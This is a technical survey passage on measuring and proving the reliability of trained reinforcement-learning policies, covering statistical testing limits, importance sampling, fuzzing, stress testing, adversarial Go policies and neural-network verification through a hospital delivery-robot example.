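### The case that counting can't reach the strictest limits

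*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli at NASA, gives the standard argument against using tests to demonstrate failure rates as low as aviation's 1 in 1 billion. Their example is a system allowed a 1 in 1 billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, which means a mean time to failure of 10 billion hours. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take 114 years on average, and one failure is too few to estimate the failure rate well.

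They also examined whether testers could find faults, repair them and extrapolate from the improvement. In an earlier experiment, one program's failure probability per input had fallen from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, it would take 23 repairs to reach the required rate, and testers would wait about 340,000 years for the 23rd fault to appear. The prospects are worse for a neural network, because retraining it to repair one fault can change its behaviour on any input.

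Testing faster than real time can reduce the time needed. Butler and Finelli calculated that testing would take 1.32 years for a system that receives one input a day and needs a tenth of a second to process it. They rejected this approach because flight controllers receive ten or more inputs a second and real-time systems tend to use all the computing power available. That objection may not apply to a small policy in a fast simulator. If 1,000 machines each simulate flight at 1,000 times real speed, 3 billion hours of flight take 125 days. These tests measure the failure rate in the simulator, which may differ from the rate in the air.

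Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in 1993 by calculating how likely a clean record is to continue. Suppose an assessor starts out regarding every failure probability between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After n clean episodes, the chance that the next m are also clean is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). When m equals n, that is about one half, so a robot with 1,000 clean deliveries has roughly even odds of making another 1,000 without a failure. On this reasoning, observing a system for a year can't make a tester confident about the next thousand years without other evidence.

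*Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applies the clean-record formula to road deaths for driverless cars. Human drivers in the United States were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. A driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that its rate is no higher. That would take 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Measuring a rate of that size to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles and 96 deaths, or about 400 years of driving by the same 100 cars. At the time of the report, Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles.

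### Ways to need fewer runs

One response is to compare the system with the people it replaces. At 25 miles an hour, human drivers have a fatality rate of about 1 death in 3.7 million hours, which is roughly 270 times aviation's limit for catastrophic failures. The hospital could likewise measure how often porters with trolleys bump into people. If they do so once in 2,000 trips, the robot needs 6,000 deliveries without bumping into anyone to show that it is no worse. Showing that a system is better takes much more testing. By Kalra and Paddock's test for a significant difference, a fleet of vehicles whose true fatality rate was 20% below the human rate would need to drive about 5 billion miles. The comparison also requires an accurate human figure, and Kalra and Paddock cite an estimate that 60% of crashes go unreported.

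Another response is to count crashes, which are more common than deaths. Bishop (2016) proposed this in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, a reply on a system-safety mailing list, and noted that seat belts and air bags will still protect people in driverless cars. Reading from RAND's graph, he estimated that the test would take about 1 million miles, or 100 cars driving 10,000 miles each. The clean-record formula gives about 1.6 million miles for reported crashes, which is still feasible. But crash counts can stand in for deaths only if driverless crashes are no deadlier than those of human drivers, which cause about one death per 174 reported crashes. A policy that avoids most minor crashes but sometimes fails to brake at all would break that assumption, and the crash count alone wouldn't show it.

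Evidence from before the test can also help. A contributor to the same mailing list, who had reworked RAND's problem with colleagues, argued in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that nobody would develop a car without abundant precautions, so road miles should add to the confidence people already have. The contributor conceded that strong claims remain hard to prove. How much a test adds depends on what the assessor still considers possible. Suppose design reviews leave an assessor 90% sure that the robot fails only once in a million deliveries, with a 10% chance that a fault makes it fail more often. If the fault would cause one failure in 1,000 deliveries, 3,000 clean deliveries cut its probability from 10% to about 0.6%. If it would cause one in 100,000, they cut it only to 9.8%. A short test can confirm that the robot has no fault that causes frequent failures, but confidence that it has no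 subtler fault still comes almost entirely from the design reviews.

In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, written at a British defence laboratory, Ashmore (2014) argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Because standards have to cover every case, they are unlikely to require quantification, and developers who only follow the standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

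Staged exposure allows approval while some uncertainty remains. RAND suggested pilot studies as one supplement to road testing, according to the trade outlet GlobalSpec. The hospital might start with one robot on one floor at night, accompanied by a porter, and expand as clean deliveries accumulate. By Littlewood and Strigini's arithmetic, after 1,000 clean deliveries the next 50 have about a 95% chance of being clean too. Small steps limit the harm a bad policy can do before somebody notices. However, the hospital still needs 30,000 clean deliveries to demonstrate its limit, and night deliveries provide little evidence of how the robot will perform during visiting hours.

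### Making failures common on purpose

The remaining approach is to get more information from each run. When an assessor simply counts failures, most runs are uneventful deliveries that add little information. To estimate a failure probability of 1 in 1 million to within about 10%, the assessor needs around 100 failures, and therefore about 100 million runs.

Importance sampling makes failures common in the test and then corrects for it. The assessor draws episodes from a different distribution, called the proposal, in which dangerous situations occur more often than they do in the hospital. The frozen policy stays the same. Only the visitors, sensor errors and starting positions change. Write h(τ) for the probability of a trajectory τ in the hospital and q(τ) for its probability under the proposal. F(τ) is 1 if the trajectory fails and 0 if it doesn't. The estimated failure probability is:

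p̂ = (1/N) Σ F(τᵢ) · h(τᵢ)/q(τᵢ)

Each failure is weighted by h/q. If the proposal makes a trajectory 500 times more common than it really is, a failure on that trajectory counts as 1/500 of a failure.

Suppose a visitor steps out at the blind corner in 1 delivery in 1,000, and the robot hits the visitor in 1 of 20 such cases, so the true failure probability is 1 in 20,000. Under a proposal in which a visitor steps out in half of the deliveries, 10,000 runs produce about 250 collisions, each with a weight of 0.002. The estimate is 250 × 0.002 / 10,000, which is again 1 in 20,000, with a standard error of about 6%. Plain counting would need about 5 million runs to reach the same standard error.

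Multilevel splitting divides the route to a failure into stages and doesn't need a proposal distribution. The assessor might run 1,000 deliveries and save the simulator's state whenever the robot comes within 50 centimetres of a person. The next 1,000 runs start from those saved states, with fresh randomness, and the assessor keeps the ones that come within 30 centimetres. After two more stages, the last being contact, the assessor estimates the failure probability by multiplying the fractions of runs that reached each of the four stages. If one run in ten gets through each stage, the estimate is 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000. This takes 4,000 partial runs, and plain counting would probably find no failures in 4,000 full runs.

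The method needs a measure of how close a run is to failure. Distance works for collisions, but it gives no warning when a robot suddenly steers into a door because of something in its hidden state. *SCARCE* (2026) notes that designing the measure by hand requires detailed knowledge of how the system fails, and learns one from data instead. Its motivating example is attempts to get language models to break their safety rules, where no natural measure of distance exists.

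### Learning where to look

Choosing a good proposal has the same problem, because it requires knowing where the failures are. In 2018, Uesato and colleagues addressed this for deep RL by using failures recorded during training, when the agent was weaker, because a well-trained agent fails too rarely to provide many examples. They trained a second network on these failures to predict which starting situations lead to failure, then drew test episodes mostly from situations where it predicted a high risk. On simulated driving and a simulated humanoid, they estimated failure rates orders of magnitude faster than plain counting. They also found that plain counting could miss failures entirely, sometimes even with as much computing as the training had used.

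In 2023, Feng and colleagues trained the simulated drivers around a driverless car to choose when to make a dangerous manoeuvre and to behave normally the rest of the time. The training discarded uneventful stretches of driving. The team reported evaluating the car 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than with ordinary driving.

The more recent *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) combines staged estimation with a mixture of proposal distributions that adapts as results come in. In numerical examples, it accurately estimated failure probabilities from 1 in 100 down to 1 in 100,000, and its advantage over two other methods grew as failures became rarer. The examples came from reliability engineering and did not include a trained policy running in a closed loop. Even the rarest failure tested was 10,000 times more common than a failure at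 1 in 1 billion.

Weighted results also need their own confidence bounds. The Clopper–Pearson bound counts every failure equally, so it doesn't apply when the weights differ. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) presents an importance sampling estimator with guarantees that hold for a finite number of samples, so assessors can make a formal statement of confidence where much earlier work gave only an estimate.

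### Failures that the sampler never proposes

The robot in the blind corner example could also face a second hazard. In 1 delivery in 5,000, a cable lies across the floor, below the robot's sensors, and the robot always snags it. The true failure probability is then 1 in 4,000, two and a half times the hospital's limit. If the proposal never generates a cable, the estimate remains 1 in 20,000 with a standard error of 6%, and the robot passes. More runs under the same proposal would shrink the standard error without correcting the estimate.

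A proposal that generates cables too rarely is nearly as bad. Suppose cables appear in one test run in a million, and each run with a cable carries a weight of 200. If 100 assessors each ran 10,000 episodes, about 99 would never see a cable and would report a failure rate of 1 in 20,000. The other would see one and report about 2%. The estimates are correct on average, but hardly any assessor gets a useful one. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls generating such cases too rarely under-coverage, and warns that it can make the estimate highly variable or cause it to collapse, even when the proposal produces plenty of failures.

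A predictor trained on an agent's early failures learns the mistakes of a poorly trained agent, such as driving into walls. It may miss the failures of a finished policy that has learned the wrong goal, because these can occur in situations that earlier versions handled well or never reached. Searches for individual failures also usually cover only part of the space where failures lie, according to *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*.

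An assessor can protect against this by drawing some of the runs from the hospital's distribution. If half of the 10,000 runs are ordinary deliveries, no weight can exceed 2, so a single unexpected failure can't dominate the estimate. But there is still a 37% chance that none of those 5,000 ordinary deliveries includes a cable. To rule out an unknown hazard at the hospital's limit with 95% confidence, the assessor needs 30,000 ordinary deliveries, the same number as with plain counting, because the speed-up applies only to failures that the proposal already covers.

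### What would make rarer failures measurable

An assessor with a fast simulator can already test failure-rate limits down to about 1 in 1 million per episode by counting failures, so effort is better directed at making simulated conditions occur as often as they would in deployment. For lower limits, progress depends on bounding the failures that the sampler could have missed.

Suppose an assessor could establish by other means that the robot can fail only when a person is within a metre at a blind corner, and that this situation arises in 1 delivery in 1,000. To show that the overall failure rate is at most 1 in 1 million, the assessor would then only need to show that it is at most 1 in 1,000 within those deliveries. That takes 3,000 clean runs instead of 3 million. This reduction is as large as importance sampling offers, and it comes with a guarantee that the robot can't fail elsewhere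 in the corridor. The difficult part is establishing that guarantee, which sampling can't do with so few runs.

Researchers would also need a fair benchmark for comparing estimators. It would contain frozen policies with several planted faults, hidden from the testers, that cause failures at known rates of 1 in 1 million or less. It would score how often each method's stated confidence interval contains the true rate. A method that reported narrow intervals and missed a planted fault would score poorly, even if it had found many other kinds of failure.

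## Searching for failures on purpose

An assessor who wants to find out how the delivery robot fails can test it directly at the blind corner, in the narrow doorway and in the crowd around the lift. To measure how often it fails, the assessor would have to match how often such conditions occur in the hospital. A successful search produces a counterexample, a specific starting situation from which the policy breaks the specification. One counterexample disproves the claim that the robot never hits anyone, and the supplier can replay it to see what went wrong.

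A search that finds no failures proves much less. The formula that turns 30,000 clean runs into a failure-rate limit of 1 in 10,000 requires runs drawn independently from the hospital's conditions, but each test in a search depends partly on the results of earlier ones. For the same reason, the share of tests that fail in a search doesn't estimate how often the system would fail in the hospital. In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Kang, You and colleagues (2026) tested one driving policy, and the simulated car crashed in 15.2% of tests with one search method and in 6.6% of random tests.

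### Altering the starting situation

Fuzzing is a software-testing technique that feeds a program huge numbers of altered inputs and watches for crashes. Pang, Yuan and Wang (2021), in *MDPFuzz*, applied it to trained policies. Their tool alters only the starting situation and then lets the episode run, because changes made halfway through could create impossible sequences, such as a bed that jumps across the corridor. For the delivery robot, a test would be a list of numbers giving the positions of the robot, the beds and the visitors. The tool works as follows:

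1. It runs the policy from many random starting situations and records each return. It then nudges each situation slightly, runs the policy again, and divides the change in return by the size of the nudge. The result is the situation's sensitivity.
2. It picks a stored situation, with a probability proportional to its sensitivity, and alters it at random.
3. It checks that the altered situation is possible and runs the policy from there.
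4. If the policy crashes, it saves the situation as a counterexample. Otherwise it keeps the situation for further alteration if the return was lower than before, or if the trajectory was unlike any seen so far.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until time runs out, which was after 12 hours in the experiments.

Suppose the robot needs 40 steps to get past a bed, but 70 when the bed stands five centimetres further out. That small change lowers the return from about 67 to about 49, so the tool keeps moving that bed in later tests.

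To judge whether a trajectory is new, MDPFuzz estimates how densely earlier trajectories cover each state and each pair of consecutive states. The density of a whole trajectory is

p(s₀) × Π p(sₜ, sₜ₊₁) / p(sₜ)

and a low value marks the trajectory as new. Pang and colleagues reported 598 crashes across five systems, which included driving policies and an aircraft collision avoider.

Mazouni and Gotlieb (2024), in *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, found serious bugs in the published code. In one task, the tool stored the end of each episode instead of the start. In another, about a fifth of the alterations changed nothing. With the bugs fixed, the tool found more failures without its novelty check in three of the four tasks. The team then rewrote the tool from scratch and gave each method 5,000 tests on each of seven tasks. Leaving out the novelty check never reduced the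 number of failures found, and in aircraft collision avoidance it raised the number by 175%. Both versions beat random testing in six of the seven tasks. They only matched it with the most reliable policy, which controlled a simulated moon landing and failed from about 0.5% of starting situations.

### Searching whole episodes

*A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) introduced STARLA, which uses a genetic algorithm to search for episodes that contain faults. It starts from a varied population of recorded episodes, some of them faulty. It creates new candidates through crossover, which joins the beginning of one episode to the end of another where the two pass through similar states, and mutation, which makes small random changes. The crossover rate is 75%, and the mutation rate is 1/V for an episode of V steps, or about one change per episode. STARLA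 scores each candidate on how likely it is to contain a fault, partly using a model trained on earlier passes and failures. The best candidates form the next generation, with some allowance for variety.

In the hospital, STARLA might take a delivery that reaches a ward door from the left and join it to another that continues from the door into a crowded bay. Because the joined episode never happened, it counts as a counterexample only if the frozen policy, run from the beginning, goes through the door and hits someone.

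In *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Tappler and colleagues look for dangerous situations before running the policy. A depth-first search attempts the task, trying one action after another. When it reaches an unsafe state, it goes back to the last state with an untried action and continues from there. The search ends with one complete safe run, called the reference trace. States on the trace where the search had to backtrack from an unsafe state are called boundary states. In the paper's small example, two of the trace's five states are boundary states. The assessor then tests the policy close to these states, because a wrong action there can lead to a failure.

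If the simulator is deterministic, this method also guarantees that every boundary state has a safe way out, since the reference trace contains one. But the simulator must be able to return to an earlier state, and a single trace covers only one route. For example, a reference trace along the main corridor provides no information about the service lift.

### Looking for the likeliest failure

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most probable failure, because a search for any failure may return a very unlikely one, such as five visitors stumbling into the robot's path at the same moment. It trains a second RL agent to control the environment while the system under test stays fixed. At each step, this agent chooses the disturbances, such as a sensor error or a person's movement, and receives the logarithm of their probability as its reward. It receives a heavy penalty if the episode ends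 without a failure. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the most likely path to a failure has the highest total reward.

In the blind corner example, the path to a collision with a visitor has a probability of 1 in 20,000 and a total reward of about −9.9. If a crash caused by two lasers failing together has a probability of 1 in 100 million, its total reward is about −18.4, so the agent learns to send out the visitor.

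*Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes the method's use on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots how to avoid other aircraft. The agent searched for near mid-air collisions, which *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) defines as two aircraft passing within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. The simulator of sensors, aircraft and pilots was too complicated to control directly, so the agent chose the seeds for its random number generators. The team tested encounters between two and three aircraft and compared ACAS X with the older system it was replacing. The developers received the results while they could still change the design. ACAS X chooses its advice from a computed table rather than a neural network, but the method needs no access to the system's internals and would work the same way on a deep RL policy.

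The probability of the most likely failure can be far below the total probability of failure. If the robot's most likely path to a collision has a probability of 1 in 1 million, and 10,000 other paths each have a probability of 1 in 100 million, those other paths add up to 1 in 10,000, which is the hospital's entire limit.

### When returns stop guiding the search

MDPFuzz and many similar tools search for failures by moving towards tests with lower returns. In *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026) argue that this stops working once a policy is good, because nearly every test then earns a high return. In Cart Pole, where a policy balances a pole on a moving cart, every successful test scores exactly 500, so the return can't distinguish a test in which the pole nearly fell from one in which it stayed steady.

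Their alternative, Prior Random Testing, does not use returns. A person first names the values that make the task hardest, such as a pole that starts at the greatest permitted tilt. The method then places each new test in the largest gap between earlier tests, giving priority to the hard values. Lin and colleagues tried it on four well-trained policies that failed in at most 226 of 100,000 random tests. The table gives the number of tests needed to find the first failure, averaged over 20 repetitions.

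| Task | Failures per 100,000 random tests | Prior Random Testing | Random testing | MDPFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | 226 | 63 | 492 | 2,341 |
| Lunar Lander | 164 | 70 | 533 | 616 |
| Mountain Car | 56 | 444 | 2,177 | 96 |
| Humanoid | 112 | 525 | 1,261 | 1,268 |

The results support the argument only in part. Mountain Car, in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, had the lowest failure rate, yet MDPFuzz needed only 96 tests there. Returns still varied between successful runs, and the failures lay inside a region of low returns, so following lower returns led the search directly to them. In Lunar Lander, some safe landings also earned low returns and could draw the search away from the failures. The search's success therefore depends on how the reward is designed as well as on how good the policy is. On Humanoid, a walking task in which 47 numbers describe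 each starting situation, the new method's lead over two other search tools, CureFuzz and QD, was not statistically significant.

Prior Random Testing also depends on a person's idea of what is hard. In Mountain Car, the failures were not quite where the researchers had expected, which slowed the method somewhat. It could take longer to find a misgeneralised goal. The CoinRun agent failed when the coin was moved, but a person listing hard levels would probably have thought of more enemies and wider pits. Spreading tests evenly can help find some unexpected failures, but it is slow because even two values for each of Humanoid's 47 numbers give about 140 trillion combinations.

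The delivery robot has the same problem as the Cart Pole policy. Its reward for a 30-step delivery is the same whether it passes a patient at 50 centimetres or at one. The temporal-logic formula gives a better signal because its margin shrinks as the robot gets closer to people. A search for smaller margins can move from a gap of 50 centimetres to 20, then 5, then a collision, even though every run before the collision earned full reward.

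Another way to reduce the number of simulator runs is to learn from the training log. *DreamTest* trains a model on recorded episodes to predict what the policy would do and how the environment would respond. It uses the model to generate several episodes from each new starting situation and estimate the chance of failure, then sends only the situations most likely to produce a failure to the simulator. With the same number of simulator runs, its best version found 29%, 22% and 79% more new failures than the strongest competing method in parking, humanoid control and driving, respectively. The model predicts failures without running the policy, so each one still needs a simulator run to confirm it.

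### Six methods on the same policies

Most developers of search tools choose their own tasks and which tools to compare against, so Kang and colleagues ran five fuzzers and plain random testing on the same three policies. Each method had five 12-hour runs per task. The tasks were Mountain Car, a two-legged walker on rough ground, and a car in the CARLA driving simulator. The policies failed 1.1%, 1.6% and 7.2% of random tests, respectively. The comparison used a version of MDPFuzz updated to account for Mazouni and Gotlieb's findings. The table shows the average number of distinct crashes each method found.

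| Method | How it chooses tests | Mountain Car | Walker | CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDPFuzz | alters sensitive situations | 5,861 | 11,945 | 291 |
| Random | at random | 5,731 | 8,026 | 157 |
| QDFuzz | seeks failures with different behaviour | 5,455 | 7,330 | 195 |
| G-Model | generates unusual situations with a diffusion model | 1,210 | 1,050 | 188 |
| CureFuzz | favours situations that a network predicts badly | 1,045 | 1,000 | 140 |
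| SeqDivFuzz | cuts short runs that resemble earlier ones | 1,048 | 97 | 77 |

Random testing came second on two of the three tasks, largely because it is fast. On the walker, it completed about 445,000 tests in the time SeqDivFuzz took for 7,400. For an assessor with a slow simulator or a physical robot, crashes per test is a more useful measure. By that measure, QDFuzz was best on the walker, with crashes in 5.6% of its tests, compared with 3.3% for MDPFuzz and 1.8% for random testing. The CARLA ranking is uncertain because the counts for MDPFuzz and QDFuzz varied between runs by more than half their average.

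The crash counts also overstate how many separate faults the methods found. Two crashes count as distinct if the starting situation or the trajectory differs, so a car that hits the same parked van from two slightly different positions counts as two crashes. When Kang and colleagues grouped the CARLA crashes by behaviour, MDPFuzz's 291 crashes fell into two groups, while the 157 from random testing fell into about six.

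A supplier may respond to a list of crashes by retraining the policy on them. Kang and colleagues did this with the walker, using crashes found by QDFuzz. A new QDFuzz search found 41.5% fewer crashes in the retrained policy than in the original, but MDPFuzz found 30.7% more. An assessor should therefore check a repair with a search method that the supplier didn't use to make it.

### Whether the policy could have avoided the crash

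A search tool needs a rule for deciding which runs count as failures, and software testers call this the oracle problem. An odd action alone is a poor sign of failure. Pang and colleagues forced a driving policy to steer fully left or right in randomly chosen frames of a ten-second drive. With one frame in 100 altered, none of 1,000 runs ended in a collision, and with half the frames altered, only 11.5% did. The policy usually recovered, so a tool that reported every strange steering command would produce mostly false alarms.

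Collisions are better evidence, but some are unavoidable. If a test starts with the robot moving at full speed 10 centimetres from a patient, no policy could prevent the collision. Pang and colleagues therefore count a crash as a bug only if an ideal policy could have avoided it from the same starting situation. Nobody has an ideal policy, so Kang and colleagues used a second, independently trained policy for each task and counted a crash as a bug only if that policy completed the task from the same start. These second policies failed in 0%, 0% and 2.5% of random tests.

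This rule gives few false alarms but can hide real faults. If both policies drive into glass doors, the tool discards those crashes as unavoidable. Shared faults are likely when both policies learned in the same simulator from the same reward. An assessor should therefore keep the discarded crashes and have someone review a sample.

An unavoidable crash may still matter to the hospital. The robot may have made the crash unavoidable a few steps before the test began, by entering a crowded doorway too fast. The assessor needs to check whether the policy can reach the test's initial state from an ordinary start. If people cause the situation, the policy didn't cause the crash, but it still counts towards the hospital's limit of 1 in 10,000. The remedy may be a lower top speed or a ban on deliveries during visiting hours.

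A crash logged during training may also have come from an earlier version of the policy. *DreamTest* reran 4,547 logged parking situations with the final, frozen policy. About 60% of the logged failures (71) became passes, while 20 logged passes became failures. Because the new failures partly offset the old ones, the drop in the failure rate from 2.6% to 1.4% understates how many logged failures did not recur.

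### Adding bounds from a model

With a complete model of the environment, an assessor can calculate which crashes are avoidable. Pranger, Chockler and colleagues (2024), in *Test Where Decisions Matter*, use such a model to choose tests and also to work out what the tests prove. The model lists every state and the probability of every move between states. For each state, their method computes two numbers:

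- the optimistic estimate, which is the chance of staying safe if the policy makes the best choice wherever nobody has checked it yet
- the pessimistic estimate, which is the same chance if the policy makes the worst choice in all those states.

The method then ranks states by how much a single decision matters:

rank(s) = the largest difference between any two actions in the optimistic estimate

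Suppose that at the blind corner the robot can still stay safe with probability 0.999 if it turns left, but only 0.90 if it goes forward, so the state's rank is the difference, 0.099. In the middle of an empty corridor, all three actions leave the probability at 0.999, so the rank is 0 and the policy doesn't need testing there. The method runs the policy in the highest-ranked states, deletes the actions it doesn't choose from the model, and recomputes the pessimistic and optimistic estimates. As it checks more states, the two estimates move towards each other. If the pessimistic estimate for a state rises to the required level, the policy is safe from there whatever it does in the unchecked states. If the optimistic estimate falls below that level, the policy fails from there.

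In a small grid world with lava and slippery tiles, the method that ranks states classified all 196 as safe or unsafe after checking the policy's choice in only 33. The policy was safe from 145 states and unsafe from 51. Choosing states at random instead required checking nearly all of them. In a drone-navigation task with 25,517 states, ranking cut the time from about 30 minutes to under five.

The drone results also show that many failures can be unavoidable. In the second-strongest wind, about 613 random tests failed, but the model showed only 15 states where the policy was unsafe and a better one would have been safe. Most of the failed tests must have started from positions where no policy would have been safe, or met unlucky gusts. In the strongest wind there were 775 such states, so the policy itself had a serious weakness there.

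Few real settings have a model like this. On a hospital floor divided into 500 squares, ten people can stand in about 10²⁷ ways, before counting beds and doors. For a skiing game with 2.2 million states, Pranger and colleagues grouped similar states and tested a fifth of each group, which cut the number of tests by up to a factor of five. But the result was no longer a proof, because an untested state in a passing group could still be unsafe. The method also requires a deterministic policy without memory, and its guarantee applies only to the model, not to the real building.

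### Why nobody can say when to stop

Without such a model, an assessor whose search has stopped finding failures can't tell whether the policy is safe or the search method can't find the failures that remain. Testers of ordinary software often address this problem by measuring coverage, the share of the program's statements or branches that the tests have run. This measure is useless for a neural network because almost any input runs all of the code, so a single delivery would score close to 100%.

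Researchers have proposed measuring how widely the tests or the resulting trajectories spread, but methods with wider spread don't reliably find more failures. MDPFuzz found at least as many failures without its novelty check, and SeqDivFuzz, which is guided by state coverage, found the fewest crashes on two of Kang and colleagues' three tasks. Different measures of spread can also rank methods in opposite orders. On the walker task, SeqDivFuzz's crashes came from eight groups of starting situations but showed only two kinds of behaviour, while QDFuzz's came from two groups and showed about 16 kinds.

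Spread still matters for avoiding blind spots. Lin and colleagues report that the QD search, which concentrates on small regions, found many failures in Cart Pole but missed one cluster entirely, and that extra tests were unlikely to reveal it. A high crash count and a wide spread are both desirable, but neither can show that the remaining failures are rare.

Comparing independent searches gives a rough estimate of how many kinds of failure exist. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by marking and releasing some animals, then counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. By the same method, if one search finds 50 kinds of failure, another finds 40, and 20 are common to both, there are about 50 × 40 / 20 = 100 kinds in total. With only one in common, the estimate rises to 2,000. Kang and colleagues found almost no overlap between the starting situations from which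 different fuzzers produced crashes. This method assumes that every failure is equally easy for both searches to find, which is clearly untrue of tools that explore different regions, so the estimate could be far too high. But such a small overlap strongly suggests that no single search came close to finding every failure.

To be accepted, a coverage measure would have to predict how much failure probability the tests have left unexamined. Researchers could validate one on policies whose failures they already know, by checking whether the tests missed fewer failures in policies with higher coverage scores. Until then, the assessor can record which methods ran, for how long and over which conditions, but can't turn that record into a probability.

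### Opponents that learn the policy's weaknesses

In a two-player game, testers can search for a system's failures by training an opponent against it. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, used RL to train a policy solely to beat KataGo, a Go program that plays far better than any human. The policy won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

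The attacking policy doesn't play Go well. In its best-known strategy, it lets KataGo build a large ring of connected stones and then surrounds the ring. KataGo doesn't recognise the danger until it is too late to save the stones. KataGo lost these games through serious blunders, so each defeat was avoidable in the sense that matters for an oracle. The attack also worked on other superhuman Go programs without further training. Human experts learned it well enough to beat such programs consistently without a computer's help.

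The weakness persisted in versions of KataGo trained to resist the attack. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (Tseng et al., 2024) tested three defended systems, and some of the defences stopped the old attacks. But newly trained attackers still won 91% of games against a version of KataGo whose developers had added positions from the attack to its training, 81% against a version that had gone through nine rounds of training against ever newer attackers, and 78% against a program with a different kind of network, a vision transformer. These attackers mostly used variations on the same ring strategy. Success against earlier attackers is therefore weak evidence of robustness, and the assessor needs to train a new attacker against the defended policy.

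These results show that average performance is a poor guide to the worst case. Suppose KataGo won a million games in a row against ordinary players. At 95% confidence, the upper bound on its chance of losing to such players would be about 3 in a million, yet it would still lose 97 games in 100 to this one opponent. The two figures are compatible because they describe different sets of games. Further wins against ordinary players would lower the bound without revealing the weakness.

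One reply is that most deployed systems, including the hospital robot, have no opponent trying to defeat them. If a failure requires a long series of moves that nobody would make by accident, it may almost never happen in normal use, and the hospital is right to judge the robot by its failure rate. The Go results show that a policy can perform very well and still lack a basic concept of its task. An unusual situation might expose that gap without any attacker, although the results don't show that this happens often.

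Whether a system has an opponent depends on who would gain if it failed. The delivery robot carries medicines, so a thief would have a reason to learn how to trap it in a doorway. A frozen policy is an easy target because an attacker with a copy can practise against it for months, and an attack that works once will work on every robot with the same weights until the supplier replaces them.

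## Proving properties of a single decision

A search can find no failures even when some exist. A mathematical proof can rule them out for a limited claim, because it covers every input in a region, including inputs that nobody has tested. The simplest claims, such as the 30-centimetre rule, concern a single decision. They hold if the network doesn't choose an unsafe action for any sensor reading of a given kind.

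### Stating the problem

Suppose the delivery robot has 16 lasers and a bed stands 25 centimetres ahead of it. Each laser can be wrong by up to 3 centimetres, while the bearing and distance of the destination stay fixed. The network f gives each action a score (y₀ for forward, y₁ for left and y₂ for right), and the robot takes the action with the highest score. The assessor defines two sets:

- X, the input region, contains every combination of readings in which each laser is within 3 centimetres of the true distance.
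- Y, the unsafe set, contains every combination of scores in which forward wins or ties, so y₀ ≥ max(y₁, y₂).

The policy is safe on X if no input x in X gives an output f(x) in Y. Testing can't establish this. Even checking only the extremes, where each of the 16 laser readings is 3 centimetres too high or too low, takes 2¹⁶ = 65,536 runs, and the worst case may lie between those extremes.

A verifier can instead compute an over-approximated output set, R(X), which contains every output that the network can produce from X and usually some that it can't. If R(X) and Y have no point in common, the policy is safe on X. If they overlap, the network may still be unable to produce any of the shared outputs from X, so the verifier has to compute a tighter set or find an input in X that leads to an unsafe action.

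A sound verifier never reports a false property as proved. A complete verifier always finds either a proof or a counterexample, given enough time. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Verification* (Landers and Doryab, 2023) also describes verifiers that report the smallest disturbance that produces a bad output. For the hospital, a result of 3.1 centimetres would be a narrow pass and 9 centimetres a comfortable one.

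### A network small enough to check by hand

Most networks that verifiers handle use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. Take a network with two inputs, d and v, and two ReLU neurons:

output = ReLU(d − v) + ReLU(v − d)

Both inputs lie between 0.4 and 0.6, and the assessor wants to prove that the output never exceeds 0.3. The output is the gap between the two inputs, so its true maximum is 0.2. Nobody could find the maximum output of a network with thousands of neurons by inspecting it, so verifiers need a mechanical method.

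Interval bound propagation carries the range of each input through the network, one layer at a time. The difference d − v lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so each of the two neurons outputs at most 0.2. Adding these two maximums gives an upper bound of 0.4, which is correct but too loose to prove the limit. The bound allows both neurons to reach 0.2 together, although one of them is always 0. Landers and Doryab attribute this looseness to intervals not recording how quantities depend on each other.

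Branch-and-bound tightens the bound by splitting the region. When d is between 0.4 and 0.5, d − v is at most 0.1 and v − d is at most 0.2, so the output is at most 0.3. When d is between 0.5 and 0.6, the two bounds swap and the total is again 0.3. The two halves cover the whole region, which proves the bound of 0.3. Splitting v at 0.5 as well lowers the bound to 0.2 in all four quarters.

Splitting becomes expensive when there are many inputs, since cutting each of 16 laser ranges in half produces 65,536 pieces. Modern verifiers therefore start from tighter bounds. In linear bound propagation, straight lines above and below each ReLU replace the function itself. For a neuron whose input x lies between −0.2 and 0.2, the line 0.5x + 0.1 is never below ReLU(x). Applying it to both neurons gives:

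output ≤ [0.5(d − v) + 0.1] + [0.5(v − d) + 0.1] = 0.2

The terms in d and v cancel, which proves the true maximum without any splitting. In larger networks the lines fit less well and the errors grow from layer to layer, so verifiers still have to split. Many split on whether a neuron's input is positive or negative instead of splitting the network's inputs.

### Exact solving and why it can be slow

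An exact solver considers two cases for each ReLU neuron, which is active if its input is positive and inactive otherwise. Once the solver fixes the case for every neuron, the network is a linear formula, and standard software can quickly determine whether any input in X leads to Y. The difficulty is that a network with 300 neurons has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

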